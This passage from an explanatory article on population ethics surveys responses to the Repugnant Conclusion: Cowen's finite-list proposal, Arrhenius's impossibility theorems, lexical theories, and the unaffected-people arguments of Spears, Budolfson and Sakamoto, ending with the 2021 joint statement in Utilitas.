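Some of the cases are more troubling than others. Ng accepts the long, dull life, and some people will think it fairer to improve everyone's chair than to spend a windfall on twenty million people who are already happy. Leaving Prometheus on his rock is much harder to accept. Cowen says the cases "suggest (but do not prove)" that other ways of limiting utility will also face counterexamples, so someone could still find a limit that handles all four.

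### Fixing the largest population first

In *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, a draft of a paper that appeared in 2004, Cowen (2001) proposed resolving the problem by limiting the populations we compare. By then he found capped value unconvincing, because under a cap an extra happy life eventually adds nothing, or almost nothing.

He supports this with an analogy to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite bliss in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The bliss doesn't have to be infinite, since for any chance, however small, some finite amount is large enough. Cowen thinks the Repugnant Conclusion works the same way. Parfit first sets the welfare of a drab life and then picks a population large enough to outweigh a smaller, happier one. If we distrust the Wager because one enormous quantity overrides everything else, we should distrust this procedure too.

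Cowen asks us to fix a finite list of populations in advance. In one of his comparisons, 50 billion people have an average welfare of 800 and 40 trillion people have an average of 0.3. The smaller population has 40 trillion units of welfare in total, and the larger has 12 trillion. At an average of 0.3, a population would need more than 133 trillion people to exceed the smaller population's total, and the list may not include one that large.

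A finite list alone makes the Repugnant Conclusion avoidable but not impossible, so Cowen adds an idea he calls modal interdependence. To judge what one life is worth, we should consider what we would think of billions like it, whether or not they exist. He believes each child would remain special to us even if we had many, whereas the thought of endless mediocre hot dogs makes a single one seem less valuable. He suggests muzak-and-potatoes lives are more like the hot dogs. If a world full of them is repugnant, we should lower the value we set on each one until that world no longer has the higher total.

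Parfit claims that for any level of welfare above zero, some population is large enough to be better than a smaller population with high welfare. Cowen reverses the order in which welfare and population size are chosen, and claims that for any maximum population size, some level of welfare is low enough to make the larger population worse. Cowen's claim doesn't refute Parfit's, because a total utilitarian, who multiplies average welfare by population size, can accept both.

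Suppose the list ends at 200 trillion people. To rank them below the 50 billion, we have to value each drab life at less than 0.2. If someone then mentions 300 trillion people, the value has to fall below about 0.13. Cowen anticipates this objection and answers that the list should have included every comparison we might later consider, so a late addition shows that we specified it wrongly. But the Repugnant Conclusion is about all possible populations, and no finite list covers those. If we keep extending the list, lives lose value whenever somebody imagines a bigger population, which seems no better than their losing value when astronomers discover one.

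The proposal also changes what the welfare figure measures, because an observer's reaction to the whole population can now lower it. Cowen replies that no instrument could measure welfare as a thermometer measures temperature, so we need judgement to weigh, say, a first-rate concert against the death of a loved one. This is a good reason to use judgement when comparing pleasures and pains, but a weaker reason to think that a life is worth less to the person living it because billions of similar lives would fail to impress an observer. Cowen admits that he has no decisive argument for the idea, and claims only that a reasonable and coherent set of intuitions avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

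The proposal restricts universal domain, one of the 1996 axioms. We can still rank every pair of populations on the list, but we no longer rank all possible outcomes.

The economist Marcus Pivato interprets the proposal differently in *Rank-additive population axiology* (2018). He says that Cowen wanted to bound the value of any single dimension, and that Sider's theory had already done this. This describes capped value, which the 2001 draft rejects. The draft limits how many people a comparison may include, but sets no particular maximum on how much their welfare can contribute.

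In his later book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen is still a pluralist, holding that well-being, justice, beauty and mercy all matter and that no single value is a "trump card". But he also adopts a "Principle of Roughness", under which two very different options can be roughly equal in value and remain so after a small improvement to one of them. If we think Beethoven and Mozart are roughly equal as composers, discovering a lovely two-minute piano piece by Beethoven doesn't oblige us to call him the better composer. This rough equality is close to Parfit's imprecise equality and is incompatible with a complete and transitive ranking.

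## Stronger theorems and the claim that no theory escapes

Cowen's axioms conflict over how far welfare can make up for a lack of other values. Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems about populations that differ only in welfare, so a theorist cannot escape them by appealing to values such as culture or dignity.

### A circle of five populations

In 2000 Arrhenius proved that no complete and transitive ranking of populations by welfare meets all six of these conditions:

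- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.** For some number *n*, adding *n* excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 lives barely worth living.
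- The ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.
- It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.
- It avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

Minimal Non-Extreme Priority excludes rules such as maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, so that one slightly bad life outweighs any number of excellent ones.

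The proof compares a series of populations, ending with the one it started from. Suppose, for illustration, that excellent lives have welfare 100 and lives barely worth living have welfare between 1 and 4. On any ranking that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, some population of excellent lives is at least as good as every population of lives barely worth living, however large. Suppose ten excellent lives are enough, and that the *n* in Minimal Non-Extreme Priority is also ten.

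| Population | Members | How it compares with the next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 at 100, one at −1 | At least as good as W | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| W | 10 at 100, 11 at 4 | At least as good as X | Addition, with the argument below |
| X | 10 at 100, 2,010 at 3 | Better than Y | Dominance |
| Y | 2,020 at 2 | At least as good as Z | Avoiding the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
| Z | 20 at 100, 2,000 at 1 | At least as good as V | Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion |

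If all five comparisons hold, V is better than itself, which is impossible.

The comparison of W with X needs several conditions. By assumption, ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4. Those 2,020 people are at least as good as X, which has the same size but is unequal and has an average of only about 3.5. So the ten people are at least as good as X. If W were worse than X, it would also be worse than the ten people, so adding 11 people at 4 to the ten would be bad. By Addition, adding 2,010 people at 3 instead would be at least as bad, so W would be at least as good as X, which contradicts the supposition that it is worse.

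This proof needs completeness. Without it, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion means only that no crowd is better than the ten, and the ten might be incomparable with some crowds. Arrhenius doubts that this helps someone who cares only about welfare. He sees no clear reason why excellent lives should be incomparable with poor ones if we can compare people's welfare.

### Why pluralism is no escape

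A pluralist might object that other values could overturn some of these comparisons. For example, Arrhenius describes a general rise in welfare that benefits only wrongdoers, which someone who believes in desert might call a change for the worse. He responds by applying the conditions only to populations that are equal in every value except welfare, and a pluralist has to rank those too.

The scoring rule used earlier to illustrate Cowen's proof shows the difference between the two theorems. Because the rule caps the value of utility, a crowded world without culture can never outscore a society with enough culture. But if two societies have the same culture, the one with more total utility scores higher, so a crowded world still outscores a small, excellent one. Arrhenius counts this as the Repugnant Conclusion. Cowen's axioms don't rule it out unless we treat average welfare as a value in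 its own right, as he was willing to do.

### Adding terrible lives to the crowd

Ng, Huemer and others accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so a theorem that requires us to avoid it does not threaten their views. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replaced this requirement with one that is harder to reject, which is that we avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On that conclusion, a population of excellent lives is worse than one that combines any number of terrible lives with enough lives barely worth living.

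Total utilitarianism implies this as well. Ten billion people at −100, together with slightly more than 20 trillion at 0.1, have more total welfare than ten billion people at 100. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can reject this ranking by giving suffering extra weight, but a fixed weight is not enough, because it only raises the number of people needed at 0.1. If suffering counts double, that number rises to slightly more than 30 trillion.

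The new condition, Weak Quality Addition, applies to additions to any existing population. It requires that adding some number of excellent lives be at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living. Arrhenius proved that this conflicts with four other conditions. One is a version of Dominance, and another says that adding enough terrible lives is never better than adding lives worth living. The remaining two concern trade-offs:

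- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one of the better off is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight loss to one person is acceptable if enough other people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.

This theorem does not assume completeness, so a theorist who leaves some populations unranked must still reject one of the five conditions. The published proof contains a mistake, which Thomas corrects in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. The proof works if we fix the number of terrible lives before choosing the existing population, which makes Weak Quality Addition slightly more demanding. Thomas thinks violating the corrected condition is not much less repugnant than violating the original.

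### Lives that small steps cannot connect

The trade-off conditions are plausible because each loss is slight, about the benefit of eating one gram of chocolate in Thomas's illustration. The proof repeats these losses until an excellent life has become barely worth living. It therefore assumes that a finite number of slight losses can take a life from one level to the other, and Carlson and Thomas pointed out that a theorist can deny this assumption.

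Thornley explains the denial with an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Haydn, who dies at 77, or the life of an oyster, which consists of mild pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day seems to improve the oyster's life by the same small amount. Yet many people think it would never become as good as Haydn's, however long it lasted.

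A lexical theory fits both judgements by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. It compares lives by their higher goods and uses lower goods only to break ties. If Haydn's life scores (5, 0) and the oyster's scores (0, *t*), Haydn's is better for every *t*. Lexical Totalism adds up each score across a population and compares the totals in the same way. It satisfies all five conditions of the 2011 theorem. A slight loss affects only lower goods, so no number of slight losses turns Haydn's life into the oyster's.

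The 2000 theorem does not depend on small steps, but a lexical theory blocks it at another point. The proof adds poor lives to population Z until the average falls below 2. If the excellent lives contain higher goods and the poor ones do not, the average always includes some higher goods, so it never falls below the average of a population without higher goods.

How plausible the theory is depends on what makes a life good. Love and autonomy seem to come in degrees, and if a slight difference in either makes a life only slightly better or worse, there is no gap. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is autonomous or meaningful at all. He also considers James Griffin's idea that an excellent life needs a combination of goods, including close relationships, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, and the chance to accomplish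 something. A life that had them all would already be quite good. Nebel acknowledges that hedonists who think all pleasures are of one kind cannot use this defence.

Nebel thinks a strict lexical order is too extreme, because it ranks a single excellent life above any number of mediocre ones. In his alternative, a population's advantage in higher goods outweighs everything else only if it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 10, one life with 5 units of higher goods is incomparable with a vast population of mediocre lives, but three such lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. However, an advantage below the threshold cannot outweigh even a trivial loss of lower goods. Nebel notes that he has since come to doubt whether incomparability is possible.

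Lexical theories do worse under Cowen's axioms. If higher and lower goods are separate values and nothing else matters, enough of the higher goods outweighs any shortage of the lower ones. This violates value pluralism, so lexical theories avoid one impossibility by allowing what Cowen calls a value dictatorship.

### Small risks in place of small losses

Thornley replies that risks come in small steps even if welfare does not. He replaces the slight loss in each trade-off condition with a slightly higher risk of a large loss. Suppose a one-in-a-million increase in one person's risk of losing all autonomy is acceptable if enough other people gain some pleasure. If we repeat the trade a million times, with new beneficiaries each time, the person is certain to lose all autonomy. By transitivity, the gains in pleasure make up for that loss. This restores the original conditions, and the contradiction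 follows as before.

The argument has the same form as the repaired version of Cowen's proof, which also needs steps of a fixed size. The fixed step is easier to defend here because it can be as small as we like. Thornley suggests an increase in risk of 10<sup>−100</sup>. Suppose a coin has that chance of landing heads. If someone had flipped it a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10<sup>−73</sup>.

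A lexical theorist who ranks prospects by their expected higher goods must say that no amount of pleasure, for any number of people, could justify this increase in one person's risk. That resembles the reasoning Cowen distrusted in Pascal's Wager, where a minute chance of one good overrides everything else. If we apply Nebel's threshold to expected amounts instead, the two prospects become incomparable. This is easier to accept, but still no amount of pleasure makes the risk worth taking. Refusing to rank risky prospects doesn't avoid the problem, because every real choice involves some uncertainty about who will exist.

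### Unaffected people and the average view

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that theories known for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion imply it too. Every real choice leaves some people unaffected, at the very least those who have already died. Philosophers usually leave these people out and compare a crowd only with a smaller, happier population. Spears and Budolfson instead start with an existing population and compare adding the crowd to it with adding the smaller, happier group.

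Suppose 1,000 people each have welfare −10. Adding 20 people at 1 brings the average to about −9.78, while adding one person at 100 brings it to about −9.89. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the 20 people above adding the one. Total utilitarianism ranks adding the one person higher, because that raises total welfare by 100 rather than 20.

Spears and Budolfson prove that a wide class of theories has implications of this kind, including versions in which terrible lives are added along with the crowd. Budolfson and Spears (2022) explain in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that the key assumption is that if we add enough people at one welfare level, the population becomes about as good, for its size, as one in which everybody is at that level. A large enough crowd can then swamp any existing population. Total, average, critical-level and variable-value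 theories all satisfy this assumption.

The example is a serious objection to average utilitarianism, but it differs from Parfit's case. In Parfit's case, for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living is better. Here, adding 112 people at 100 to the 1,000 people at −10 would raise the average to about 1.08, while no number of people at 1 could raise it even to 1. Average utilitarianism would favour the poor lives again only if the miserable population were larger. Spears and Budolfson's definition allows this because we choose the existing population after learning how many excellent lives are available. Arrhenius's Weak Quality Addition fixes the existing population first, and average utilitarianism satisfies it.

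The reason for preferring the crowd is also different. On the total view, the crowd wins because it contains more welfare, while on the average view the 20 people win because they raise the average, though none of the 1,000 miserable people suffers any less. Spears and Budolfson point out that lives at exactly zero would raise the average too.

They reply that unaffected people, perhaps long dead or on a distant planet, cannot make a repugnant choice acceptable. This is persuasive, but it shows only that the average view is wrong to let such people influence the ranking, not that everyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must accept that influence.

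The main theorem does not cover some theories, including lexical theories and those that weight people by their rank from best off to worst off. Spears and Budolfson cover more of these by extending the definition of repugnance to trade-offs among a fixed number of people. On a lexical theory, one more minute of opera for one person could outweigh lifelong intestinal pain for everyone else, if the pain counts only as a lower bad. This resembles Cowen's argument from comfortable chairs and the torture of Prometheus, and Spears and Budolfson name him and a 1977 paper by B. Anglin as forerunners. Their claim that every plausible theory has some repugnant implication therefore relies on both their theorem and a broad definition of repugnance.

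Defenders of views on which happiness cannot offset suffering can reply more directly. If only suffering counts, the 20 lives at 1 are no better than the one at 100, whoever else exists, and a crowd that includes people in agony is worse than any group of excellent lives. Such a view implies neither the Repugnant nor the Very Repugnant Conclusion, even when we allow for unaffected people. Spears and Budolfson exclude it by assuming that raising one person's welfare, while lowering nobody's, always makes a population better. The view also implies that the painless destruction of all life on Earth would be best, a consequence Parfit found terrible.

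### Avoiding both conclusions at a price

In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2022, revised April 2024) constructs two rules that avoid both conclusions. One ranks populations by their negative welfare and uses positive welfare only to break ties. Under this rule, a single life with welfare slightly below zero is worse than any loss of happiness.

The other rule adds two terms. The first rises with total welfare but has an upper limit. The second is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of all *n* people's welfare levels multiplied together), which the rule sets to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. With the first term capped at 100, a population of 10,000 people at welfare 200 scores nearly 300, while a population at welfare 1 scores less than 101, however large it is. But adding one person with zero welfare to the 10,000 cuts their score to just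 under 100, and no improvement in the other lives can then raise it above 100.

Sakamoto calls these results unacceptable, since one neutral life could ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions. The geometric-mean rule violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, so it does not refute Arrhenius's 2000 theorem. If the population of excellent lives is already large enough, adding one slightly bad life removes the rule's whole second term, and no number of further excellent lives makes up for this.

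The paper also proves that the impossibility returns under somewhat stronger requirements, including that the ranking of two additions never depends on unaffected people. Sakamoto is unconvinced by Spears and Budolfson because their broader version of the Repugnant Conclusion does not seem clearly counterintuitive, and because their theorem relies on assumptions about lives with welfare near zero that many acceptable rankings violate.

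### What a counterexample can show

Cowen concluded that if every theory has repugnant implications, finding one does not refute a theory, and we have to ask whether its rivals have worse ones. This also weakens arguments by elimination, since the remaining theory may face objections as serious as those used to dismiss the others.

Arrhenius is more pessimistic, writing in 2000 that his theorem casts doubt on "the whole project" of finding a moral theory that fits our considered beliefs. By 2011 he thought we seemed forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified, because justification requires consistency and our beliefs are inconsistent. He argues that giving up the transitivity of "better than" does not help, because he can restate the theorems in terms of what we ought to choose, and every available action then turns out to be wrong. But if our beliefs are inconsistent, it follows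 only that at least one of them is false. A theory that drops one can be consistent, and we might still have good reasons to accept it.

Spears and Budolfson think we should stop trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. They argue that if every plausible theory implies some version of it, it cannot help us choose between theories. Cowen's comparative approach instead suggests that the Repugnant Conclusion can still count against a theory without ruling it out, because theories can imply different versions in different circumstances, and some versions may be much worse than others.

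In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors, including Spears and Budolfson, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate. They left open whether the correct theory, if experts ever agree on one, will imply it. The signatories disagree about much else. They include Ng, who accepts the conclusion, and Geir Asheim, who had worked with Zuber on a theory designed to avoid it.
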